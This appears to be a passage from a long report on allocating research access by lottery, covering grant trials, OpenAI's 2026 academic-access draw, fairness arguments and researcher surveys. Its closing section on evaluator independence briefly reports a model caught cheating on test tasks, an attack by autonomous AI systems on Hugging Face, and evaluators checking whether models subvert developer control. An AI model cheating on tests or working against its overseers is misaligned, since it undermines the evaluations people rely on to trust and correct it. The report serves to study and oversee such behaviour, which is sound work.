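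A developer that wants a lottery to save applicants' time should therefore set a low pass mark, publish it, and say near the top of the form that every application above it has the same chance of being selected.

### The quality of the research

The Volkswagen Foundation's comparison comes closest to testing a lottery against merit review. A jury selected some projects and others were drawn by lottery from the same pool, so the foundation could follow both sets. DORA reports that the two sets had very similar publications, patents, later funding and career effects, and that the foundation saw no significant difference in quality.

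The result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the jury added nothing. Even if each method had chosen half of the 183 grants, a comparison of that size would miss an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. The US citation data implied that merit review would gain roughly that much across a whole pool of applicants. The jury had also rejected the weaker proposals before the draw, so those that remained differed less in quality. The finding is better evidence that a jury struggles to rank good proposals than that it can't recognise bad ones.

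*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers of New Zealand's grant lottery to test whether winning a grant makes researchers more productive. It followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Relative to the losers, winners published at 0.95 times the rate (95 per cent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and gathered citations at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43).

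These intervals are too wide to be useful, since the grants could have reduced publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. HERC, the Oxford health economics centre that took part, calls the study inconclusive but an important proof of concept. The results are inconclusive partly because a lottery with generous odds produces few losers to compare with the winners. Only 30 applications lost the New Zealand draw in its first seven rounds.

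In *Funding high-risk research*, the Austrian evaluation, Vingre and colleagues write that the lottery made applicants' past citations matter less to who won and made signs of novelty, such as publications that combine distant fields, matter more. A random draw would be expected to reduce the influence of citations, but it can't favour novel work by itself. If novelty did count for more, the reason must be either which proposals the jury put in the pool or luck. Vingre and colleagues describe the result as only indicative, because few proposals reached the draw.

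They also found that citations varied more among 1000 Ideas projects than among projects in the fund's ordinary grant programme. After statistical adjustment, the standard deviations of their citation measure were 3.01 and 2.45. Unsuccessful applicants to the two programmes differed almost as much, at 2.97 and 2.52, although this difference was not statistically significant. The simplest explanation is that 1000 Ideas attracts people whose work varies more in its success, whether or not they win, but the wider spread among funded projects would also fit a scheme that takes bigger risks. The programme also differs from the ordinary one in its anonymous review, short grants and stated tolerance of failure, so nobody can tell how much the lottery contributes. The FWF intends to keep the programme, including the possible draw, if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows.

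Some indirect evidence comes from grants that a funder would normally have refused. Wang reports that when a US economic stimulus law briefly increased the budget of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, it funded 165 projects that had scored below its usual line, alongside 458 that had scored above it. The two groups earned statistically indistinguishable numbers of citations per million dollars. The extra grants were smaller and shorter, which may have inflated their citations per dollar. But the result fits the view that projects just below a funding line are worth nearly as much as those just above it.

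Wang also tested the "golden ticket", an alternative to the lottery for rescuing unusual work. It lets one reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and the Villum Foundation has used a version since 2017. Wang imitated the rule by choosing the rejected machine-learning papers whose highest score was furthest above their second-highest. When the number of extra places equalled a tenth of the papers accepted, these papers did about as well on later citations as a random selection. Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentiles higher than the golden-ticket group. A reviewer with only one ticket might choose more carefully than this rule allows, but one reviewer's enthusiasm appears to be weak evidence that work will be well cited.

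The British Academy's trial should eventually produce much better data on the effects of small grants. Each round receives about 900 applications, and the draw leaves roughly 240 winners and 300 losers, more than six times as many people as in the New Zealand study. Researchers at the University of Oxford are asking applicants for permission to track their publications before and after the draw. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and the first three years were too short to show results.

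Yet even that study can't show whether merit review would have chosen better projects, because the Academy asks its assessors only whether an application is good enough. Finding out would require the test suggested earlier for developers, a draw among applicants with a wide range of scores. None of these funders has published such a test. It would mean paying for the detailed reviews that most of them adopted a lottery to avoid, but a developer could run it on a random tenth of its applications and keep most of the saving.

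## OpenAI's 2026 lottery for free model access

In August 2026, OpenAI chose among thousands of researchers with something close to a full lottery, which hardly any research funder has tried. It had opened the programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, on 29 July, promising free access through 2027 to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers. Axios reports that each seat was roughly equivalent to a ChatGPT Pro account, which costs $200 a month. Each grant had five seats, so a researcher who filled them all would get about $12,000 worth of access over a year.

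The roughly 13,000 applications arrived within 12 days. OpenAI then sent new applicants to a waiting list and announced the draw for the first 10,000 seats. Its launch text hadn't mentioned a lottery, so the people already in the pool didn't know when they applied that chance would decide. Their numbers are therefore not evidence of whether a lottery attracts different applicants, as the British Academy's lottery appears to have done.

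OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained why it preferred a lottery to review. It said at launch that its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", and a review panel would have had to make such decisions, weighing number theory against tuberculosis drugs. Cost is a weaker explanation, because at the earlier rate of two half-hour reviews per application, review would have cost about $490 per winner, or 4 per cent of the list price of a full grant. But it would also have taken 13,000 hours of expert reading, and OpenAI had promised the first seats that summer.

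### Who could enter

The University of Oklahoma (2026) described the rules for this round in a letter to staff. Applicants had to be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers in an eligible scientific field, at a degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity. They also had to verify their affiliation, briefly describe how they would use the models, and provide a paper from the past three years on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv, sites where scientists post papers before journals publish them.

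Before any draw, these rules excluded independent researchers, people at nonprofits and companies, historians and economists. Doctoral students could get in only if an eligible colleague invited them. The rules also excluded scientists who publish only in journals, which probably hurt much of engineering more than physics and mathematics, where researchers routinely post papers early. The institutional rule left out small colleges, whose staff may have the least money for subscriptions, even though OpenAI says it doesn't want the benefits of AI "concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs".

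Requiring a recent paper made the lottery more workable, because staff can check for one in a minute and the requirement keeps out people with no research plans.

The programme serves science in general, not research on AI safety. Axios points out that people who study AI itself often want a model's weights (its learned parameters) and training data, which the programme does not provide. A safety researcher in a computer science department could enter the draw, but credits from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program would better suit a project that needs thousands of automated prompts.

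### The odds

If all 13,000 applicants were eligible and every winner took five seats, 10,000 seats would cover 2,000 winners, or 15 per cent of applicants. The odds would be better if some applicants failed the eligibility check, or if winners had fewer collaborators and OpenAI gave the unused seats to other applicants.

| Share of applicants eligible | Chance of winning with five seats per grant | Chance with three seats per grant |
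|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 26% |
| 80% | 19% | 32% |
| 60% | 26% | 43% |

The draw may also have been larger than planned. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by mid-November, twice the announced number. If they had all come through the lottery in teams of five, 4,000 applicants, or 31 per cent, would have won. But some institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in the United States and the École normale supérieure in France, had access from the first day, so some of the 20,000 probably never entered a draw.

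### From a draw to a queue

In November OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 researchers and changed most of the terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives the new rules.

| | August round | November round |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lottery among eligible applicants | First-come, first-served |
| Grants | About 2,000 if every winner takes five seats | 50,000 |
| Seats per grant | Up to 5 | Up to 3 |
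| Total seats | 10,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| Plan | ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| Evidence of research | A paper on one of three preprint sites | Any published research in an eligible field |
| Collaborators | From the same institution | From any academic institution |

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. There is almost no other public evidence of how applicants reacted, and it's unclear what they disliked. Some may have objected to selection by chance, and others to the long odds or the wait. If the odds were the main complaint, 50,000 grants would have mostly resolved it under either rule.

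OpenAI says it switched from Pro to Plus to serve more teams, since most pilot participants would have stayed within the cheaper plan's limits. That is sensible for the typical user, but the lower limits constrain the heaviest users, who may be doing the most ambitious work. In OpenAI's figures from the summer, nearly 7 per cent of requests from the top fifth of users in each field were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5 per cent for everyone else. OpenAI could start every team on Plus and upgrade those that keep reaching the limit, much as NAIRR lets projects begin with a small allocation and ask for more.

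The new rule favours people who apply quickly. It also favours those who heard about the programme in August, because OpenAI promised to email the waiting list before applications opened on 23 November. It is unclear whether that list included people who lost the draw. The size of the first wave suggests that 50,000 grants might last a while, so speed may not have mattered much. Merit review would have been hard to run at this scale. If 100,000 people applied, two half-hour reviews of each application would occupy 50 people full-time for a year.

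### Measuring what access does

OpenAI lost an easy way to find out whether free access helps research when it gave up the lottery, because the winners and losers of a draw are alike on average. People who get in under first-come, first-served are probably keener and better organised than those who apply too late, so they might publish more even without free access.

The August draw is unusually well suited to such a study because every applicant supplied a paper with their name on it. OpenAI could therefore look up later papers by winners and losers without surveying either group. The programme's current terms allow OpenAI to use application data to study how people use ChatGPT, and to combine that data with public data.

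How small an effect a study can detect depends on the size of the two groups. With n₁ winners and n₂ losers, the smallest difference it can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is

d = 2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For 2,000 winners and 11,000 losers, d is about 0.07 standard deviations. Suppose researchers post an average of three papers a year, with a standard deviation of three. The study could then detect an increase of 0.2 papers a year, or 7 per cent. With 50 winners and 280 losers, d is 0.43, and access would have to add 1.3 papers a year for the study to detect it, which is more than most people would expect from a chat account.

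The size of the smaller group has the most effect on d. With 2,000 winners, following a million losers would lower d only from 0.068 to 0.063, while following 2,000 losers would raise it to 0.089. A developer can therefore interview only a sample of the losers, which helps because interviews cost far more than counting papers. It should also count grants rather than seats. Five people who share a grant win or lose together, so 10,000 seats provide only about 2,000 independent results.

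### When losers get access anyway

Researchers who lost the draw could still use a frontier model by paying for ChatGPT themselves, using a university subscription, or joining a winning colleague's grant as a collaborator. They could also use models from a competitor such as Anthropic, whose *Claude Team plan for scientists* is free at first for academic and nonprofit researchers and then discounted.

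Suppose 90 per cent of winners and 40 per cent of losers use a frontier model heavily. Winning then raises the share of heavy users by 50 percentage points, so the average difference in outcomes between the groups is half the effect of heavy use. The smallest effect of heavy use that the study described above could detect doubles from 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, and for the small study from 0.43 to 0.86. Restoring the original precision would take four times as many people.

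An analyst should compare all winners with all losers, including winners who never logged in and losers who bought a subscription, and then divide the difference by 0.5 to estimate the effect of using the model. Excluding those people would make the groups different again, because someone who pays $200 a month is probably richer or keener than the average applicant. The undivided difference is also useful because it measures what free seats add when researchers can get access in other ways. That is close to the research value a developer should care about when it gives seats away.

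The November round created a bigger problem for the August comparison. Losers could apply for a free Plus account from 23 November, at most 15 weeks after the draw. Comparing winners with losers after that date measures the benefit of a head start and a more generous plan, which is probably smaller than the benefit of access itself. Fifteen weeks may be long enough to show whether winners write more code or finish more drafts, but few projects go from idea to paper in that time. OpenAI could have kept the comparison going by making a random group of losers wait a year, but this would have been hard to justify once it had places for them.

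### Testing the rule

Comparing lottery winners with losers can show how access affects researchers, but not whether a lottery picks better recipients than a panel would. Testing that usually requires a much larger trial.

*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) includes a worked example based on a British health research programme. Applications that meet a minimum standard are randomly assigned to either a lottery or the usual committee, and the trial later compares how much the two sets of funded studies benefit patients. The trial would need 264 funded studies to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which means 1,320 applications if a fifth succeed. The programme's panels could supply about 180 suitable applications a year, so allocating the grants alone would take 7.3 years. Stafford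 and colleagues would expect the final results in about year 17, after allowing for the research itself and its slow adoption in medicine.

The sample shrinks so much because only funded projects have results to compare. In another of their examples, a call with 100 applications yields only ten awards, though its 400 reviews are plenty for studying how reviewers behave.

OpenAI had almost ten times the required number of applications in 12 days. It could have set aside 1,300 of them at random, asked reviewers to pick the best 200, and drawn another 1,800 winners from the rest. That would have let it detect a difference as small as 0.21 standard deviations between the two sets of winners, which is less than the roughly 0.3 that the US citation data implied for merit review. At $75 per application, the reviews would have cost just under $100,000.

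The result could still mislead, because reviewers might pick people who would have published more with or without ChatGPT. To test whether reviewers can identify the people who gain most from access, a developer could have them score every application, ignore the scores in the draw, and then check whether winning made more difference to high scorers than to low scorers. With 13,000 applicants, the smallest detectable difference between the two effects would be about 0.14 standard deviations, twice the smallest effect detectable by simply comparing winners with losers. If OpenAI has kept the applications from the August round, it could still run this test by having reviewers score them without knowing who won. The descriptions of intended use were brief, but a real review would have had to rely on the same text.

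Some questions can be answered without a trial. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow" experiments, in which a funder keeps its usual rule and calculates whom another rule would have chosen. OpenAI could take the August applications in the order they arrived, mark the first 2,000, and compare their countries, career stages and institutions with those of the whole pool. This would be an easy check on whom first-come, first-served favours, though applicants may hurry more when they know that speed counts.

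Even a good experiment covers only the people who apply, as Merle Jacob of Lund University pointed out in her review of the paper by Stafford and colleagues. Scientists who applied within 12 days of the launch were probably more interested in AI than most. They might gain more than others because they put in the effort to use it well, or less because they already had subscriptions.

### What the pilot report measured

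OpenAI studied its pilot but did not compare participants with applicants who lost the lottery. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million research messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in the programme. All three work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. To protect privacy, they had software sort the messages by type of research activity and looked only at the results.

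Reading and learning accounted for 28 per cent of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication for 27 per cent, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. These figures describe how people used the tool, so no comparison group is needed.

In a survey of 251 participants, reported by 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, scientists estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. The estimate was nearly three times as long for coding and about twice as long for developing ideas. About 45 per cent said that having to check or correct the answers limited their value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts the estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts,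 are bad at judging their own productivity.

Even accurate answers could overstate the time saved. Suppose a scientist spends ten hours a week using ChatGPT on tasks that would have taken 19 hours without it, an apparent saving of nine hours. If the scientist would have skipped a third of that work without AI, the rest would have taken 12.7 hours, so the real saving is 2.7 hours plus whatever the extra work is worth. The comparison between tasks is more believable, since someone who exaggerates the benefit for coding probably exaggerates it for other tasks too.

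The survey's most quoted result is even weaker evidence, because it consists of forecasts by people who had chosen to apply for the tool. Nearly 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner, but they were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

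In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google (2026) report similar answers from a different group. The more than 600 scientists they surveyed reported saving nearly seven hours a week, but also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a heavy demand for checking AI output. If experiments and checking now limit a laboratory's output, its members could each save seven hours a week and still finish few extra projects. Comparing the papers that lottery winners and losers go on to publish could detect this, while a survey about time would miss it.

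## Fairness arguments and what researchers accept

Even if a trial showed that reviewers choose better projects than a draw does, a developer might still prefer the draw because it is fairer. The philosopher John Broome bases his argument for this on what the allocator owes applicants, while the philosopher Peter Stone bases his on which considerations the allocator should keep out of its decision.

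### An equal chance instead of an equal share

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires choosing at random among people who want something that can't go to all of them. His theory depends on claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because the allocator owes it to them. A hospital might want to treat a surgeon first so that the surgeon can save others, but that benefit doesn't give the surgeon a claim. He argued that fairness requires the allocator to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts.

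When a good can't be divided, an equal chance at it is the nearest substitute for an equal share. If two equally sick patients need the only dose of a drug, a coin toss partly satisfies both claims by giving each patient an equal chance of getting it, even though only one will.

On this view, fairness concerns only how people are treated relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that candidates who all get the same amount have been treated perfectly fairly, even if they get "none at all".

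A developer with 100 places and 700 equal claimants could therefore be perfectly fair by giving nobody access. Drawing 100 names gives up some fairness to do some good. The point that *Treating Broome Fairly* stresses also means that an equal share for everyone is fairer than any draw when credits are divisible and a small share is still useful.

One objection is that research access exists to produce results, not to satisfy claims. Broome's theory allows for this, because he thinks other reasons can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that a coin toss would be the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway because that does so much more good. In *Fairness versus doing the most good* (1994), he finds the same conflict in the rationing of medical resources.

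A developer should likewise choose the better project when it is clearly better, but noisy scores often leave this unclear. At a reliability of 0.2, an application that scores 0.1 standard deviations above another is actually better only 51 per cent of the time. If it scores two standard deviations higher, it is better 76 per cent of the time. In the first case a draw loses almost nothing, so even a weak fairness argument can justify it.

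The objection is more serious if researchers have no claims at all. A company that gives away chat seats probably doesn't owe one to anybody. A public programme such as NAIRR is different, because taxpayers fund it to serve the country's researchers. Applicants to either can also expect it to follow its published rules, but an honest merit review would satisfy that claim as well as a lottery would.

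Claims can also be unequal. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, explains that Broome proposes a weighted lottery for such cases. If one person's claim to a single place is twice as strong as another's, their chances should be two-thirds and one-third. Critics reply that such weights are almost impossible to calculate. It would certainly be hard to tell whether one researcher's claim is 1.5 or 2 times as strong as another's.

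Broome's distinction between claims and other reasons suggests that having a better project does not give a researcher a stronger claim to access. Good results mostly benefit other people, so they are a reason to choose a project, but they do not mean the developer owes the researcher access. Need is a more natural basis for a claim, so Broome's theory fits a lottery weighted by need better than one weighted by review scores.

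### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone's argument can apply even where nobody is owed anything. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks lotteries are appropriate when it is essential to stop bad reasons from affecting a decision. He calls this the "sanitizing effect". A lottery also excludes good reasons, so it is the right method only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

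Stone's test suits a company's programme better than Broome's argument does. The company may be free to give its seats to anyone, yet still have bad reasons for its choices, such as rewarding customers or avoiding critics. But a full lottery also excludes good reasons, namely what reviewers know about the projects. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications for 150 places, using that knowledge raised average quality by 0.70 standard deviations at a reliability of 0.2. Stone's test doesn't determine how much quality to give up to avoid favouritism, so two reasonable people could apply it to the same programme and disagree.

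A lottery prevents bad reasons from influencing selection only in the step it replaces, so they can still affect who enters the draw. In simulations by Feliciani and colleagues, tie-break lotteries were not meaningfully fairer than ordinary peer review.

Organisers can also let reasons influence the outcome after the draw. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, describe a partial lottery at the University of Leeds for internal grants to improve research culture. Staff checked the gender, race, disability and career stage of the winning teams, and the protocol allowed them to repeat the draw if the winners came disproportionately from a privileged group, though they didn't need to. But if organisers can redraw until they like the result, applicants have to trust their judgement again. Organisers who want a particular mix of winners should adjust the odds before the draw instead.

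Applicants can't tell whether a draw was fair by looking at who won. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, makes a related point by separating fair outcomes from fair treatment, which shows only in the allocator's intentions. A developer could make its draw easier to trust by publishing a numbered list of anonymous entries, then choosing among them with a random number it doesn't control, such as the result of a later public lottery.

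### What to tell the losers

Merit review can give rejected applicants a reason. Spiekermann argues in *Good reasons for losers* that a lottery can too, but that equal chances beforehand are not enough. It must also be true that the loser could easily have won.

An ordinary draw passes this test, but some procedures that only look random do not. If a developer secretly accepts applicants in alphabetical order, someone named Zhou who doesn't know the rule might estimate a one-in-seven chance of winning, but could not easily have won.

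The same problem affects the common defence of lotteries that peer review is already one. *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation* (Stafford, 2024) quotes the economist Pierre Azoulay's remark that the current system gambles with scientific careers anyway, "just in a haphazard way". That is a fair reply to people who think a draw would introduce luck for the first time. But if most reviewers dislike an applicant's topic, a different panel would probably have rejected the application too, while a draw would have given it a real chance.

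Applicants who lose a lottery have a reason to accept the result, because they could have won, but the result doesn't help them improve their projects. At Leeds, staff told losing applicants either that their proposal was fundable but fell below the cutoff set by available funds, or only that it had not been selected. One applicant couldn't tell from this whether the proposal had entered the draw. Davies and Ingram concluded that they should have made this clearer and sent applicants the reviewers' decision on each of the six criteria. Colleagues told them that losing by lot is easier to accept, but frustrating because there is nothing to fix before applying again.

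Applicants for small credit grants would lose little feedback under a lottery, since Anthropic already doesn't reply to those it rejects. A threshold lottery could even give them more, because it takes almost no effort to send applicants a list of the criteria they passed and failed.

### Weighted lotteries and reserved places

In 2020, hospitals in Pittsburgh had too little of the antiviral drug remdesivir for all their eligible COVID-19 patients, so they allocated it by weighted lottery. Essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had 1.25 times the ordinary chance of getting it. Patients likely to die of another illness within a year had half the ordinary chance.

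The hospitals gave people from poor neighbourhoods a higher chance because of their disadvantage, which is close to a claim in Broome's sense, and gave dying patients a lower chance because the drug was likely to do them less good. New patients kept arriving, so the hospitals could not hold one draw for everybody and set the odds from expected supply and demand. A developer with rolling applications could do the same.

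A similar rule could favour researchers without institutional money. Suppose 700 researchers apply for 100 places. 200 of the applicants have neither a university licence nor the budget for one, and 70 per cent of the other 500 would buy access if they did not win a place. The last column shows the number of winners who would otherwise have had no access.

| Rule | Chance without institutional money | Chance for others | Places for those without money | Winners who would otherwise have no access |
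|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 14.3% | 14.3% | 29 | 50 |
| 1.25 times the chance | 16.7% | 13.3% | 33 | 53 |
| Twice the chance | 22.2% | 11.1% | 44 | 61 |
| Three times the chance | 27.3% | 9.1% | 55 | 68 |
| Only those without money may enter | 50.0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

Pittsburgh's weight of 1.25 would shift only about five places to applicants in need. Doubling their chance would shift 16 and still leave everyone else a reasonable chance of winning. If access is the developer's only aim, it should admit only applicants in need. A weighted lottery makes more sense if the developer also wants results from well-funded laboratories, or doubts that it can identify need accurately.

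Some applicants might lie about their funding. If 100 of the 500 applicants with funding falsely said they had none, the doubled chance would fall from 22 to 20 per cent, and researchers without funding would get 40 places instead of 44. That loss is tolerable, and a developer can prevent some of it by checking which universities already buy its products.

Reserved places are an alternative, but their effect depends heavily on the order in which staff fill them. Suppose staff put all 700 names in one random order and reserve 25 places for researchers without money. If they fill the reserved places first, those go to the group members highest on the list, most of whom would have won anyway. The group ends up with about 29 places, the same as without a reserve. If staff fill the 75 open places first, the group wins about 21 of them and then gets the 25 reserved places, about 46 in total.

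A developer should therefore publish the order as well as the number of reserved places. Reserved places work better than weighted lottery chances when there are few places, because they guarantee a minimum. If a lottery for a dozen places doubled the chances of researchers without money, they would still get two or fewer places in about one draw in twenty.

### What applicants in New Zealand thought

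The most informative survey of whether researchers would accept lotteries covers people who had applied for New Zealand's Explorer Grants. Liu and colleagues invited 325 applicants, and 126 (39 per cent) replied. Asked whether randomisation was "an acceptable method" of allocating these grants, 63 per cent said yes, 25 per cent said no and 12 per cent were unsure. For other types of grant, support fell to 40 per cent, with 37 per cent against.

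Winners were much more favourable to lotteries than people whom the panel had rejected. Liu and colleagues surveyed the 2019 applicants before the results came out, and subtracting the other groups' answers from the totals gives the answers of these applicants.

| Applicants | Replies | Accept a lottery for Explorer Grants | Accept one for other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won, 2013–2018 | 23 of 38 | 78% | 57% |
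| Lost the draw, 2013–2018 | 5 of 14 | 60% | 0% |
| Rejected by the panel, 2013–2018 | 48 of 199 | 44% | 25% |
| Did not yet know the result, 2019 | 50 of 74 | 74% | 50% |

Winners were also more likely to reply. If each group in the earlier rounds had replied at the same rate and its answers had not changed, support for the Explorer lottery would have been about 50 per cent instead of 55, and support for a lottery for other grants would have been 28 per cent instead of 33.

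The 2019 applicants are probably the best guide to what people think of the lottery before they know their own results. Their response rate was 68 per cent, and they were nearly as favourable as the winners. But they had just chosen to enter a scheme that used a lottery, so researchers who objected strongly may not have applied.

Many supporters accepted a lottery only if the applications in the draw were of similar quality. Ten people suggested funding outstanding applications directly and drawing lots among the rest. Hiding applicants' names from reviewers was more popular than the lottery, with 89 per cent in favour.

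### Full and partial lotteries

In a German survey, most participants opposed allocation by pure chance but would try a random element combined with peer review (Philipps, 2022, *Research funding randomly allocated*). *VORAUS* (Johannsen and Philipps, 2024) reports that the survey went to 2,150 researchers with doctorates in Lower Saxony, working in biology, chemistry, physics, engineering and history, and that only 283 (13 per cent) gave usable answers. The questionnaire was in German, which put off some of the state's foreign scientists.

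The *VORAUS* questionnaire asked respondents under what conditions they could imagine using a lottery to award research money. More than two-thirds rejected a draw among all formally correct applications. But 59 per cent accepted one among applications reviewers had judged worthy of funding, and 62 per cent accepted one after a scientific jury had found the projects feasible and original. The response rate was so low that the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is convincing because the same people answered all three items.

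Researchers can strongly support peer review and also support partial lotteries. *Blind Luck* (Roumbanis, 2019) cites a survey by the company Publons in which 78 per cent of 4,700 researchers called peer review the best way to allocate grants. Many of them might accept a threshold lottery, since reviewers still decide who enters it.

Even the German respondents who accepted lotteries saw few uses for them. Most would allow one when applications were equally good, when ideas were risky, when sums were fairly small, or when fewer than 5 per cent of applicants could win. Few wanted one for individual research projects or buying equipment. Philipps also found that established and less established scientists had very similar views of random elements, although they judged peer review differently.

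The general public may be harder to persuade. In *Lottery or Triage*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents preferred an expert committee to a lottery for allocating vaccines, though the size of the preference varied considerably by country. The result is only a loose guide to opinion about grants, because research credits, unlike vaccines, usually don't save lives.

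### Sceptics at Leeds

Small trials can explain objections that don't show up in a percentage. Leeds received 32 applications and funded 12, but only six entered the draw and only one won it. Twelve of the 31 applicants and seven of the 14 reviewers answered Davies and Ingram's questionnaire.

Four applicants said the university's reasons for the lottery had not convinced them at all, three said they were somewhat convinced, two mostly and two totally. One gave another answer. Two of the four who were not at all convinced had won grants, so disappointment can't explain all of the opposition. Three applicants said the lottery had influenced their decision to apply, all negatively. Reviewers were more favourable, with five of the seven mostly or totally convinced.

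Some applicants thought it unfair to reduce careful work to luck. One wanted the university to consider disadvantage case by case, which an equal draw can't do but a weighted one partly can. A reviewer called it "really dissatisfying and wrong" when the strongest proposals in the draw lost to ones that were merely good enough. Another reviewer realised that passing more proposals would lower each one's chance of being drawn. A reviewer who cares about one application could therefore fail its rivals to improve its odds, so a developer should not let an applicant's supporters or competitors set or apply the pass mark.

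Neither survey shows much about people who lose a draw, although they have the most obvious grievance. The New Zealand survey included five people known to have lost. At Leeds, Davies and Ingram report outcomes for ten of the applicants who replied, none of whom had lost.

### Why funders draw lots

Funders have tended to give fairness as their main reason for using lotteries. In *Why draw lots?*, Woods and Wilsdon (2021) studied six funding bodies. According to Davies and Ingram's summary, the funders wanted a fairer way to decide once peer review had reached its limits, one that ignored applicants' backgrounds and fields. They also worried about explaining the system to researchers and about damage to their reputations. The six funders had already taken an interest in lotteries, so they are not a representative sample, and the study is better evidence of why some funders adopt lotteries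 than of why most do not.

### Opinion about model access

No one appears to have published a survey of researchers' views on how developers should allocate access to AI models, and little is known about the feedback that led OpenAI to drop its lottery.

The grant surveys suggest that many researchers would accept a threshold lottery for small credit awards, and that a full lottery like OpenAI's would meet more resistance. But the German respondents were thinking about research grants, on which jobs can depend. They might object less to a random draw for a chat account they could otherwise buy for $200 a month.

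A developer could find out whether applicants support a lottery by adding a question to its application form. The question should state the size of the award, the odds and whether anyone will review the applications, because support in the earlier surveys depended on such details. Everyone would answer before the draw, and the developer could ask the losers again afterwards. About 1,070 replies from a random sample would be enough to estimate support to within three percentage points, and OpenAI had 13,000 applicants in its first round.

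## Independence and security when access is deep

A developer that chooses who examines its models has a reason to choose people it expects to be lenient. This hardly matters for chat access, but an outsider with deep access may find something that delays a release or embarrasses the company. Deep access also does the most harm when misused, so the developer can't simply give it to whoever wins a lottery.

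### Incentives and evidence

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They called the developers gatekeepers, who can favour research that fits their priorities or threatens their business less. They also found that when developers let outsiders test unreleased models, the tests mostly covered risks the developers were already worried about.

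That pattern could have an innocent explanation, since a company that fears biological misuse has good reason to invite biologists. A record of critics being turned away would be much stronger evidence of favouritism, but it would be hard to collect because a developer that works by invitation has no list of the people it did not invite.

Evaluators have their own reason to be gentle, since blunt reports may lose them future work. Suppose a developer has a 90 per cent chance of inviting an evaluator back after each assessment, and never returns to one it has dropped. The evaluator will carry out nine further assessments on average. If blunt reports lower the chance to 80 per cent, the average falls to four.

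Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has rules to limit the pressure to report favourably. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for payment at market rates but refuses payment that depends on the outcome. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating its models. These rules remove the direct reward for a favourable report, but Apollo still depends on developers for future access.

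Some evidence suggests that evaluators hold back when they negotiate access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, a member of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, described it as "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level" and said it could get some things it doesn't ask for. Another commenter thought evaluators had good reason to keep special access quiet, so that other groups wouldn't pester developers for it too. Others objected strongly. These are individuals' opinions, and asking for less access doesn't mean that an evaluator softens its findings.

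In at least one case, a developer's power to approve a summary did not keep an unfavorable finding out of it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The summary still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on test tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. OpenAI chose METR again five months later. Readers can't rule out subtler pressure, though, because they can't compare the approved text with earlier drafts.

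### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the one behind a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to work inside the company developing the model, with the same access as employees. Apollo would get some of that work, but this doesn't affect its point about timing.

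On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

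OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
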